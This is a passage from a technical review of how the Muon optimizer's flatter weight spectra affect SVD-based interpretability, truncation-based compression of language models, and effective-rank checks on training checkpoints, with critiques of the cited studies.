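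The gains can also break ties between singular values. Suppose the rows of W_Q are perpendicular and all have length a, and the rows of W_K are perpendicular and all have length b. The singular values of W_QᵀDW_K are then ab times the absolute values of the diagonal entries of D. If those absolute values all differ, the SVD is unique up to signs, and its directions are those of the rows of W_Q and W_K. A researcher who left out the gains would instead find every nonzero singular value tied at ab. DeepSeek-V4 trains its normalization weights with AdamW, so Muon doesn't even them out.

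### Position and latent attention

GPT-2 adds position information to its token vectors, but Pythia and Llama use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. For token vectors x and y a distance m apart, the score is xᵀW_QᵀR_mW_Ky, where R_m is a rotation, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance. In the limiting case, all these matrices have the same flat spectrum, but a given query direction matches different key directions at different distances.

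Franco, Rohr and colleagues deal with this by applying the rotation to the token vectors instead, which leaves one matrix, W_QᵀW_K, for each head. The singular directions then describe the adjusted vectors, so one has to undo the rotation to find what a head reads from the residual stream at a particular distance. Cho and colleagues introduce their channels with a formula that has no rotation, although Llama uses rotary encoding.

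Rotary encoding also gives a way to split a score without an SVD. A head with 128 rotary coordinates has 64 pairs, each rotating at its own speed, and the score is the sum of the pairs' contributions. Mixing coordinates from different pairs would change what the head computes, so this split is well defined even if all the singular values are equal. It shows which rotation speeds a head relies on, and so how its attention depends on distance, but a pair may not correspond to a readable feature.

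In latent attention, the QK circuit is a product of four matrices, a compression matrix and an expansion matrix for the queries and another such pair for the keys. Muon orthogonalizes the updates to each matrix separately. If all four had perpendicular rows of equal length within each head, their product would again have equal singular values. But all heads in a layer share the compression matrices. If one of these has a steep spectrum, many heads could have similar top directions, which would reflect the shared compression more than anything specific to each head.

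Kimi K2 also splits each attention score into two parts. The content part does not depend on position, and the rotary part uses rotary encoding with a key that all heads share. QK-Clip scales the content query and key by √(τ/S) each and the rotary query by τ/S, which shrinks both parts by the same factor and leaves the shared key unchanged. The content part is easier to decompose because it has a single QK matrix that is valid at every distance. If a head attends mainly by position, such as one that attends to the previous token, its scores may depend mostly on the rotary part.

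## What is lost when weak directions are removed

A singular direction with a small singular value can still contribute most of an attention score, so we can't infer from the energy of the top directions how much of a model's behaviour depends on them. Truncation tests this directly by deleting the weak directions from the weights and measuring how much worse the model performs. Researchers who compress language models do this routinely, and one group has done it to models trained with AdamW and with Muon.

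### A severe test

An m × n matrix can be compressed by keeping its top k singular directions and storing them as two thin matrices. *ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives the fraction of parameters that remains as k(m + n)/mn, which is 2k/n for a square matrix. Removing 20% of a square matrix's parameters therefore leaves only 40% of its directions, and removing 40% leaves 30%.

Keeping only the largest singular values can severely damage even models that predate Muon. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters this way. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose from 5.68 to 20,061, which is not far from random guessing among the model's 32,000 tokens. LLaMA-65B's perplexity was only 11.27 after the same treatment. So keeping the top directions of the raw weights didn't preserve the smaller model's behaviour, which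 fits the finding that learned masks preserved GPT-2's predictions better than the largest singular values did. The test is crude, though, because it damages every layer at once, and later layers receive inputs that earlier ones have already distorted.

### What the weakest directions carry

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) ranked the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity.

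Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups further down the spectrum did steadily less damage, but the lower groups still mattered. The attention output matrices were much less sensitive overall. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing groups from the middle.

Random matrix theory predicts the range of a random matrix's singular values, and the researchers treat values outside that range as signs of learning. The feed-forward matrices had such values at both ends of the spectrum, where the input directions also tended to line up with eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This alignment would be expected if large inputs make the weak directions important, but it doesn't show that the inputs are large there. The measure takes the best match among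 all the eigenvectors, including those along which the inputs hardly vary.

Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the values after fine-tuning, but barely changed when they removed them beforehand. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. Someone who reads only the top directions of a fine-tuned model could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

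These models also predate Muon. In a perfectly flat matrix, the ten groups would be arbitrary, so the experiment would no longer be informative.

### Weighting the directions by their inputs

To deal with the failure of plain truncation, compression researchers run sample text through the model and record the inputs to each matrix. ASVD (activation-aware SVD) measures the average absolute size of each input coordinate and multiplies the matching column of W by that size, raised to an adjustable power. It truncates the SVD of the scaled matrix, then undoes the scaling. Yuan and colleagues also test how sensitive each layer is to truncation and keep more directions in the sensitive ones. Attention layers tolerated truncation better than feed-forward layers.

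ASVD ignores correlations between input coordinates, so its singular values don't equal the error that truncation causes. In an example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

SVD-LLM takes the correlations into account. The reason this works takes only a few lines, which Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *LatentLLM*. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, the average of xxᵀ over the sample. Let R be its square root, the symmetric matrix with RR = C. If W′ is a rank-k replacement for W, the average squared error in the output is

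E‖(W − W′)x‖² = tr[(W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ] = ‖WR − W′R‖²,

where the last expression is the sum of the squared entries. If R is invertible, W′R can be any matrix of rank k, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies to WR. The best choice of W′R is the sum of the first k terms in the SVD of WR, and multiplying by R⁻¹ gives W′. The error left over is the sum of the discarded squared singular values of WR. This is the input-weighted SVD, which compression papers usually call whitened SVD.

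(SVD-LLM uses a triangular matrix S with SSᵀ = C instead of R. The two differ only by a rotation on the right, so WS and WR have the same singular values and output directions, and both lead to the same W′.)

The terms also have a simple meaning. Write the SVD as WR = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …. Then

W = s₁a₁(R⁻¹b₁)ᵀ + s₂a₂(R⁻¹b₂)ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along R⁻¹bᵢ and writes along aᵢ. On the sample text, the readings have a mean square of one, and the average product of any two different readings is zero. The squared singular value sᵢ² is therefore the mean square of the matrix's output along aᵢ, and the directions aᵢ are the principal components of the outputs, computed without subtracting the mean. If the outputs have a large mean, the top direction may mostly reflect it.

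The optimum applies to one matrix's output, not to the whole model's predictions. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) therefore estimates how much each input-weighted singular value contributes to the model's loss. *SAES-SVD* (2026) uses the inputs that the compressed earlier layers produce.

### How far the ranking depends on the sample

SVD-LLM's advantage over ASVD depends on the test text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took their sample from WikiText-2, following ASVD's procedure, and tested LLaMA-7B on three collections of text. PTB is mostly newspaper text and C4 is web text. These are the perplexities after removing 20% of the parameters:

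| | WikiText-2 | PTB | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 8.35 | 7.34 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 16.22 | 15.84 |

ASVD roughly doubled the perplexity on all three datasets. SVD-LLM did much better on WikiText-2, the dataset its sample came from, but was barely ahead of ASVD on the other two. When 30% was removed, SVD-LLM was clearly ahead on all three, with a perplexity of 26.39 on PTB against 70 for ASVD. So the input-weighted directions capture something general, but part of their apparent quality comes from testing on the kind of text used to choose them.

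### Truncating models trained with Muon

Dolatabadi and colleagues compressed three model architectures, each trained once with AdamW and once with Muon. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2 (the same collection as above) after removing 20% or 40% of the parameters:

| Model | Optimizer | Original | ASVD, 20% | ASVD, 40% | SVD-LLM, 20% | SVD-LLM, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AdamW | 25.39 | 61.91 | 1,678 | 39.36 | 142.39 |
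| | Muon | 19.20 | 29.87 | 17,097 | 27.89 | 52.14 |
| Olmo2-1.4B | AdamW | 20.58 | 35.89 | 873 | 26.65 | 51.62 |
| | Muon | 17.80 | 738.86 | 39,947 | 20.13 | 27.22 |
| Llama3-1.8B | AdamW | 18.75 | 27.19 | 719 | 24.27 | 51.68 |
| | Muon | 15.39 | 19.13 | 1,444 | 18.04 | 26.39 |

With SVD-LLM, the Muon models did better in every case, partly because they started with lower perplexity and partly because it grew less. At 40%, perplexity grew 1.5- to 2.7-fold for the Muon models and 2.5- to 5.6-fold for the AdamW models. Evidently, a fairly small set of directions can preserve most of a model's performance even when its weights are flatter, provided the inputs are used to help choose those directions.

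The ASVD results are less consistent. With 20% of parameters removed, the Muon-trained Qwen and Llama held up better, but the Muon-trained Olmo collapsed. Its perplexity worsened, and its average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 49.6% to 33.0%. Yet SVD-LLM removed the same share of Olmo's parameters and raised its perplexity only to 20.13. The model can evidently work with far fewer directions, but ASVD kept the wrong ones or divided them badly between layers. At 40%, ASVD broke all six models. The Muon models had the higher perplexities, but the ranking of broken models is weak evidence of how they worked before.

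The accuracy figures also weaken the case for Muon under SVD-LLM. At 20% compression, average accuracy fell by about 5.7, 4.0 and 4.7 points in the AdamW-trained Qwen, Olmo and Llama, and by about 6.0, 3.2 and 7.4 points in the Muon-trained ones. Two of the three Muon-trained models lost more accuracy than their AdamW-trained counterparts, though all three started higher and remained more accurate. Dolatabadi and colleagues used SVD-LLM's default settings, so the perplexity test text probably resembled the sample text, which would make both sets of models score better.

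They also tried a third method, *Dobi-SVD* (2025), which uses gradients to learn where to truncate each layer. At 40%, it left the Muon models with perplexities of 20 to 23 and the AdamW models with 27 to 34. Learning the truncation points makes this a weaker test of the original weights, and fine-tuning afterward weakens it further because it can repair what truncation removed. Their main results therefore include a misleading comparison for Llama at 40%, between an AdamW model with extra fine-tuning, which has a perplexity of 27.94, and a Muon model apparently without any, which has 26.39. Without fine-tuning, the AdamW model has a perplexity of 51.68, as shown in the table.

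As with the stable-rank measurements, the AdamW and Muon runs differed in learning-rate schedule and apparently in weight decay, so the table can't isolate the optimizer's effect. Comparing Muon with NuMuon is cleaner because both used the same schedule and weight decay. NuMuon gradually narrowed its updates to a quarter of the available directions. For Llama at 40% under ASVD, the model trained with NuMuon had a perplexity of 20.56, against 1,444 for Muon. Under SVD-LLM the gap was much smaller, 19.18 against 26.39. Full-rank updates therefore seem to make weights harder to truncate, especially when the truncation method uses only rough information about the inputs.

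None of these experiments tests whether a person can read the surviving directions. Good perplexity after truncation shows that the remaining directions are enough to predict text, but every one of them could still be an unreadable mixture. The experiments also truncate all types of matrix at the same time, and they truncate the query, key, value and output matrices individually instead of truncating each head's QK and OV circuits.

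### When the inputs supply the whole ranking

Suppose W is a square orthogonal matrix, so that WᵀW = I and all its singular values are equal. Then

(WR)ᵀ(WR) = RWᵀWR = RR = C.

The squared singular values of WR are therefore the eigenvalues of C, and the vectors bᵢ are its eigenvectors. W determines the output direction of each component but doesn't affect their order, so any other orthogonal matrix with the same inputs would give the same ranking.

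For example, take a 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix whose inputs have the second-moment matrix

C = [5 4; 4 5].

Suppose W has two equal singular values and the second-moment matrix of its inputs has eigenvalues 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Each singular direction of W holds half its energy, but keeping the top input-weighted direction preserves 90% of the output's energy. ASVD doesn't help here if the two input coordinates have the same average size, because it scales both columns of W equally and the singular values stay tied. The direction it keeps could preserve anywhere from 10% to 90% of the output's energy.

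This may be part of why ASVD failed on the Muon-trained Olmo while SVD-LLM succeeded. It can't be the full explanation, since ASVD worked reasonably well on the Muon-trained Qwen and Llama at the same compression rate. Computing the spectra of the scaled matrices in all three models would show whether Olmo had more nearly equal singular values.

Weighting by the inputs helps interpretation because it can separate associations that have equal singular values in the weights alone. When the "doctor" and "luthier" associations in the earlier head are tied in this way, the SVD of the weights may return any mixture of them. If 99% of the head's inputs are "doctor" and 1% are "luthier", the input-weighted singular values are in the ratio √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1, and the SVD returns the two associations separately. But their order reflects only how often each word occurs. In a sample of articles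 about instrument makers, "luthier" would come first, and if both words were equally common, the tie would return.

### Applying the method to attention heads

The right inputs for an OV circuit are averages of source-token vectors, weighted by the head's attention fractions. Koike-Akino and colleagues left attention out of their OV calculation and used the vectors of individual tokens instead. They found that compressing the value and output matrices jointly worked no better than compressing them separately, and they attribute this to the missing attention pattern.

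For a QK circuit, they weight both sides and decompose R W_QᵀW_K R. The squared singular values of this matrix add up to the average squared attention score when the destination and source tokens are drawn independently from the sample. This isn't quite the same as influence on attention, because the softmax cancels any term that raises all of a destination token's scores equally. Subtracting the mean from the source vectors before computing their second-moment matrix removes the part of each term that comes from that mean.

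In a head with a flat value matrix, the weights still determine which d_h-dimensional part of the residual stream the head reads, so the inputs can only be used to rank directions within that space. The sample must also contain enough varied tokens to make C invertible. Koike-Akino and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C, which keeps it invertible when data are limited.

More seriously, directions with little energy on the sample can be essential on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets. They computed the top singular directions of the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, then projected the keys and queries onto those directions. On new sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, four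 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions. On unseen patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. They found similar gaps when they simplified models trained on Java code and tested them on other programming languages.

Friedman and colleagues decomposed keys and queries rather than input-weighted matrices, but both methods keep whatever is large on the sample. An input-weighted list therefore describes a head's behaviour on a particular text sample, and anyone publishing one should name that sample. Repeating the calculation on very different text, such as code instead of encyclopedia articles, would show which directions appear in both. A direction that appears in only one sample may still be real, but its rank depends as much on the text as on the head.

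## Effective rank as a check on training checkpoints

People who monitor training usually reduce each matrix's spectrum to a stable rank or an effective rank and plot it across checkpoints; they rarely look at individual singular directions. A sharp fall may mean that a layer has collapsed onto a few directions. A slower fall from the value at random initialization may mean that the layer has begun to learn structure. A low value late in training suggests spare capacity that compression could remove, and some researchers also take it as a sign that the model will do well on new data.

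Most of the evidence for these readings comes from models trained with Adam or similar optimizers. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues, who found that effective rank falls broadly during training. In grokking, where a small network memorizes its training examples long before it learns the general rule, the fall coincided with the switch to the general rule.

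The evidence on spare capacity and memorization comes from Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*. They trained a small language model with Adam and a penalty that lowers rank, then cut each matrix down to its own effective rank. This preserved the model's quality, but keeping fewer directions made it sharply worse. They also tested the penalty on a digit-recognition task with 60% of the training labels replaced at random. Accuracy on clean test data was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, because the networks memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

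A drop in effective rank may mean the same thing under Muon as it did under Adam, but a high effective rank is harder to interpret, because Muon tends to keep it high whether or not a matrix has learned much.

### What an untrained matrix scores

The earlier baselines for a square matrix come from an n × n matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n. Its total energy, the sum of its squared entries, is about n. For large n, its largest singular value is close to 2, so the largest energy is about 4 and the stable rank is about n/4. The energies follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the entropy of the energy shares comes to ln n − ½. The effective rank from energies is therefore n·e^(−1/2), or about 0.61n.

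For an m × n matrix with m smaller than n, the same theory gives

stable rank = m / (1 + √(m/n))²

effective rank, from energies = m·e^(−m/2n)

Narrower matrices score higher, as a share of the largest rank they could have:

| Untrained matrix | Stable rank | Effective rank, from energies | Effective rank, from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| One side four times the other | 44% | 88% | 97% |
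| One head's query matrix, 128 × 4,096 | 72% | 98% | over 99% |

A stable rank of 40% would be high for a square matrix but low for a single head's query matrix, so an average over a whole model mixes these scales.

Shehper and Vaswani found that the unembedding matrices of their 3-billion-parameter models started out roughly as this theory predicts. Some training code initializes certain matrices to zero or to orthogonal matrices, and the formulas don't apply to those. A checkpoint saved before the first training step gives the right baseline for any matrix that doesn't start at zero.

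### The same amount of learning, two different readings

Suppose n = 1,024, and training adds a learned part with an energy of 360 to the random starting matrix. That is about a quarter of the new total. Training could put all of it into ten directions with a strength of 6 each, or spread it evenly over all 1,024 directions with a strength of 0.59 each. Random matrix theory gives approximate readings for both:

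| Matrix | Stable rank | Effective rank, from energies | Effective rank, from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 256 | 621 | 824 |
| Ten learned directions | 37 | 360 | 780 |
| 1,024 equal learned directions | 270 | 640 | 830 |

Training changed the two matrices by the same amount, measured by energy, but the evenly trained one has a slightly higher effective rank than an untrained matrix. A clear fall in effective rank is therefore good evidence that training has changed a matrix, but the lack of a fall is not evidence that the matrix is unchanged.

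The measures also differ in sensitivity. Ten strong new directions cut the stable rank by 86% but the effective rank computed from singular values by only about 5%. Most of the studies below use the singular-value version, so a small difference in their curves can reflect a large change at the top of the spectrum.

Weight decay shrinks the random starting weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step. After a long run with strong decay, almost nothing remains of them, so a high rank must come from the updates. By contrast, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, trained for only 5,000 steps, with a peak learning rate η of 0.0006 and a decay strength λ of 0.01. Those settings shrink the starting weights by at most 3%, so every spectrum they measured still includes nearly the full contribution of those weights.

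### Higher rank and better models don't always go together

Beneventano and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT, a GPT-2-style model. The entropy of the normalized singular values was higher with Muon in every type of layer and at every checkpoint. The average gap was 0.38 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), which corresponds to an effective rank about 1.46 times as high.

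For one attention matrix, they also report effective ranks of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. These numbers come from a different formula:

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This effective rank is never higher than the entropy version computed from singular values. By the same formula, an untrained matrix of this model's width would have an effective rank of at least 550, so both optimizers had concentrated the weights into far fewer directions, though Muon did so less than the other optimizer.

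They then trained a small vision transformer to classify images. Muon kept the stable rank high in both models. With AdamW, the stable rank fell in the language model but not in the vision transformer, where AdamW also beat Muon. The language model results, in which preserved rank went with lower loss, gave no way to predict this.

An AI system wrote the paper except for one section, in which the human authors explain that they gave the system a research prompt, reviewed its drafts over five rounds, and inspected the proofs and experimental logs. One appendix figure is still a placeholder, although the text quotes results for the quantity it was meant to plot. The language comparison used only one run per optimizer. The 0.38 value agrees in direction with what Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

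Shehper and Vaswani provide a stronger reason not to compare ranks across optimizers. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with Adam and with Muon on datasets of different sizes. Each model saw 2 billion tokens in total, so the models with small datasets repeated them many times and began to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on new text. They tracked the unembedding matrix, which Adam updated in all runs.

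The stable rank of the unembedding matrix was about 15 to 20 whether or not a model overfitted, because its top singular value was three times the next. Effective rank distinguished the overfitting models when Muon trained the rest of the network, but only faintly when Adam did. In the Muon runs, the unembedding's energy spread across more singular directions as the model overfitted, so a more even spectrum in this matrix was a warning sign. In comparisons between optimizers, however, the more even spectra of Muon's hidden matrices have usually come with lower loss.

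### Including the inputs

Shehper and Vaswani mainly study another quantity, the log-alignment ratio (LAR), which depends on a matrix's inputs as well as its weights. Let qᵢ be the energy share of singular direction i, as before, and let aᵢ be the share of the inputs' energy that lies along vᵢ. For a matrix with n input coordinates,

LAR = 1 + ½ log_n(q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + …)

The ratio is high when the inputs concentrate on the same directions as the weights. It equals 1 if everything lies along one direction, and about ½ if the weights and inputs are unrelated, as they are before training. Calculating it takes little compute because it requires only the average sizes of the weights, inputs and outputs, not an SVD.

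Averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices, the ratio's highest value was about 0.05 lower with Muon than with Adam. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means that for a matrix with 4,096 input coordinates, the sum inside the logarithm was about 2.3 times as large with Adam. Shehper and Vaswani attribute the gap to Muon's more even weights.

The Muon runs had weight decay and the Adam runs had none. Adding decay to Adam hardly changed the ratio in the unembedding, but that test was not reported for the hidden matrices. Decay may not explain the gap, since it removes random starting weights and should, if anything, make the learned directions stand out more.

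The ratio doesn't solve the problem of the high reading. If a square matrix has equal singular values, every qᵢ is 1/n. The sum is then 1/n whatever the inputs are, and the ratio is exactly ½, the same as for an untrained matrix.

You can also measure the rank of a layer's representations, the vectors it produces on real data. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* does this for its shape classifiers and finds that representations, like weights, have higher stable and effective ranks with Muon. In the final layer of one architecture, the effective rank of the representations was about twice as high with Muon as with Adam, and accuracy was 82.1% compared with 76.9%. The researchers don't claim that the higher rank caused the higher accuracy.

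The rank of a model's weights and the rank of its representations needn't change together. In the GPT-2-style models described earlier, activations were only slightly more spread out with Muon than with Adam. The rank of the representations is the more direct check for whether a model has collapsed onto a few directions when it processes text.

### Changing the rank on purpose

*Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) introduces a family of optimizers between Muon and gradient descent with momentum. They replace the momentum USVᵀ with US^pVᵀ, where p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1/3, the paper's usual choice, singular values of 1 and 0.001 become 1 and 0.1, whereas Muon would make both 1. This strengthens the weaker directions but keeps them smaller than the stronger ones.

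Dong and Sawin trained models from scratch with Muon and with another optimizer. Effective rank, computed from singular values, declined slowly with Muon. With the other optimizer, it dropped sharply early on and kept falling, and the loss was worse. Muon still did better when they repeated the comparison using exact SVDs instead of their fast approximation. Using a faster fall in effective rank as a sign of better learning would therefore have led to choosing the worse run.

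Fine-tuning gave the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and allowed eight attempts per problem. The model solved 48.3% of the problems with p = 1/3, 46.4% with AdamW and 41.8% with Muon. The order was the same when they started from a model they had pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers doesn't explain the ranking. Their rank curves cover only training from scratch, so they can't show whether lower-rank weights account for the gain with p = 1/3.

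Andriianov and colleagues lower the rank through weight decay instead. Their spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so unlike ordinary weight decay, it changes the shape of the spectrum. If a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1, its top direction holds 82% of the energy. Subtracting 0.5 from each leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which raises the top direction's share to 93%.

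The subtraction uses the same Newton–Schulz iteration as Muon, but applies it to the weights instead of the momentum. An orthogonalized step can thus make a spectrum steeper as well as flatter. Beneventano and colleagues use the same three singular values to show that Muon-style steps don't necessarily flatten the weights in their regression model.

In a 257-million-parameter model trained with Adam, a decay coefficient of 0.7 cut the mean effective rank (computed from singular values) by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss on held-out text by only 1.1%. To compare optimizers, Andriianov and colleagues looked for the coefficient at which each one gave a mean effective rank of about 300. It was 0.8 for Adam, 0.4 for Muon, and 4 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each entry in its update.

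The amount subtracted at each step is the coefficient times the learning rate, and learning rates usually differ between optimizers, so Muon's lower coefficient doesn't mean that its weights are easier to concentrate. The loss is more informative. As the rank fell, it rose steeply with Muon and much less with Adam and Lion. Andriianov and colleagues show this only as curves, but they consider the increase large enough to make the combination unattractive.

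One possible reason, which they also raise, is that Muon keeps strengthening weak directions while the decay keeps weakening them. The Muon-trained models may also have been using more of those directions. In either case, an effective rank that is a reasonable target for an Adam-trained model may be a poor one for a Muon-trained model. Muon-trained models may still have some spare capacity, since several of them held up fairly well under input-weighted truncation.

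### Flat experts in Kimi K2

Readers can easily attribute a flat spectrum to the wrong cause. In *Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex*, a model card on Hugging Face, Mooring (2026) examined the output matrices of Kimi K2's feed-forward layers. In two mixture-of-experts layers, the top 64 directions of a typical expert held only 8.2% and 10.0% of the energy. In the one ordinary feed-forward layer, the top 64 held 3.7%. Mooring attributes the flat spectra to training in an 8-bit number format and doesn't discuss the optimizer, although Moonshot AI trained the model with a version of Muon.

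The explanation is wrong because Moonshot AI kept Kimi K2's weights in a 16-bit format during training, according to the model's technical report. The company stored some activations in 8 bits to save memory, but didn't compute in 8 bits because early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic could harm the model. The confusion probably arose because the released weights are in 8 bits.

The comparison with other models is also too small and inconsistent to support the claim. Mooring presents the idea as a hypothesis based on three models with flat spectra, and uses values from only three of Kimi K2's 61 layers. The table lists one of the other two models, Bonsai 8B, as trained in 16 bits and compressed to 1 bit afterwards, which contradicts the claim that training precision determines whether a spectrum is flat or steep. The table also lists Gemma 4 as having a steep spectrum, but its top-64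 share of 4.1% is the lowest in the table and far below Mooring's cutoff of 15%. The text gives a share of 80% to 90% for 16-bit models.

An untrained baseline would have helped. Each expert matrix is 7,168 × 2,048, so 64 directions would hold 3.1% of the energy if the spectrum were flat, and about 7% if the matrix were random. The trained experts are only slightly more concentrated than random matrices. This low concentration might be due to Muon, but it might also be due to how little of the text each expert sees, since the router sends each token to just 8 of 384 experts. Moonlight offers a better comparison because only the optimizer differed, and entropy was higher with Muon.

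Stable rank, a second measure, would have given a different impression of the ordinary feed-forward layer. The layer's three largest singular values (10.7, 8.6 and 8.1) and its top-64 share of 3.7% imply a stable rank of at most about 1,000 out of a possible 7,168, or 14%. Any large random matrix would have a stable rank of at least 25% of the maximum. By this measure the layer is clearly more concentrated than at the start of training, which fits the low stable ranks that Dolatabadi and colleagues found in the same model.

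### Comparisons that still work

Effective rank is most useful for following one matrix through one run. The matrix's shape and optimizer stay the same, so dividing each reading by the value before training shows how far the spectrum has moved from random. But a change in the training recipe can also change the effective rank. Dong and Sawin switched from Muon to p = 1/3 for the last 500 steps of some runs, which lowered the loss. A fall in rank after such a switch would reflect the new update rule more than what the model had just learned.

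Judging whether a curve is normal requires a reference run with the same optimizer, and preferably the same settings. A healthy AdamW run is a poor reference for a Muon run because Muon's rank could fall a long way and still be above AdamW's. Qi and colleagues point out that comparisons of Muon with other optimizers often also involve query-key normalization, QK-Clip, weight decay or different learning rates.

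Tracking stable rank and effective rank together helps show where in the spectrum a change occurred. If stable rank falls while effective rank holds, one or a few singular values have probably pulled away from the rest, and the top directions are worth reading. If both fall, the spectrum as a whole has become more concentrated. If neither changes, the two measures can't distinguish a matrix that has learned a great deal from one that has learned almost nothing.

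The starting weights can help tell those two cases apart. Multiplying them by all the 1 − ηλ factors so far gives what weight decay has left of them, and subtracting this from the current weights gives the sum of the updates, each shrunk by later decay. The energy of that sum shows how far training has moved the matrix, and its spectrum excludes the random starting matrix that makes an untrained layer look well spread. A large sum still doesn't prove useful learning, because Muon takes steps of nearly the same size even when the gradient is mostly noise. Restoring the matrix to its starting weights and measuring the rise in loss would directly test whether the updates were useful.

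## Which other weight-based methods depend on a steep spectrum

How much Muon should affect other weight-based methods depends on how they use the spectrum. Methods that read only the top few singular directions need those directions to have clearly larger singular values than the rest. Methods that compare norms or eigenvalues still give a result when the spectrum is flat, but the same number can mean something different. Methods that choose their directions in some other way, such as by neuron or by training on data, should be affected least. Few of these methods have a published test on a Muon-trained model, so most of the expected effects below are derived from algebra.

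### Singular directions of feed-forward matrices

A feed-forward layer multiplies the residual vector by one or two matrices that expand it into a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate (a neuron), and multiplies the result by an output matrix. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split these matrices into pairs of singular directions and treat each pair as a "detector-effector unit". The input direction detects a pattern, and the matrix writes along the output direction in response. They then use Subspace Contribution Analysis to measure each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. The method needs no training, and on GPT-2 models it found the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate interpretable model.

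GPT-2 predates Muon, and Wang and colleagues found that the feed-forward output matrix, among others, has a clearly flatter spectrum under Muon. For a hidden vector h and a token with unembedding vector t, singular component i of the output matrix contributes roughly σᵢ(vᵢ·h)(uᵢ·t) to the token's score. As with attention scores, when singular values are equal, another valid SVD can divide the total differently, so the component that contributes most in one decomposition may not exist in the other.

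Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, decompose blocks of a matrix instead of the whole. They cut its input columns into tiles, usually 512 wide, and keep the top two singular directions of each tile. They then run text through the model and measure what share of the matrix's output energy lies along each output direction, minus the share along a random direction. They tested Gemma-2-2B, which Google released in 2024, before Muon. The table gives the average share per direction for two of its 26 layers, numbered from 0:

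| Matrix | Tiled SVD | Whole-matrix SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 |
| Attention output, layer 6 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 |
| Attention output, layer 18 | 0.383 | 0.102 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single global SVD summarizes these matrices poorly, but their comparison is unfair to the global SVD. The attention output matrix has 2,048 input columns, so the default width gives four tiles and eight directions. The eight whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so together they can hold at most 100% of the output's energy, an average of 0.125 each. Their average of 0.102 in layer 18 means they held about 82% of it. Directions from different tiles don't have to be perpendicular, and their average of 0.383 adds up to more than 300%, so they must largely repeat each other.

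The result that all 182 matrices passed the tests is also weaker than it sounds. The code tries several tile widths and keeps the best passing trial, and two types of matrix passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced the raw weights with versions adjusted using the model's activations.

Tiling would not necessarily avoid the problem of equal singular values. Gemma's attention output matrix is taller than it is wide, so if its singular values were all equal, its columns would be perpendicular and equal in length. Any subset of those columns would be too, so every tile would also have equal singular values. The feed-forward output matrix has four times as many columns as rows, so its columns can't all be perpendicular, and its tiles could have uneven spectra even if the whole matrix had equal singular values. Someone could check the tiles' spectra in a Muon-trained model without running any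 text through it.

### The unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix is the most likely to have a steep spectrum, because AdamW usually trains it even when Muon trains everything else. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) computes the SVD of this matrix and lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 directions. The method takes five lines of code and needs no input text.

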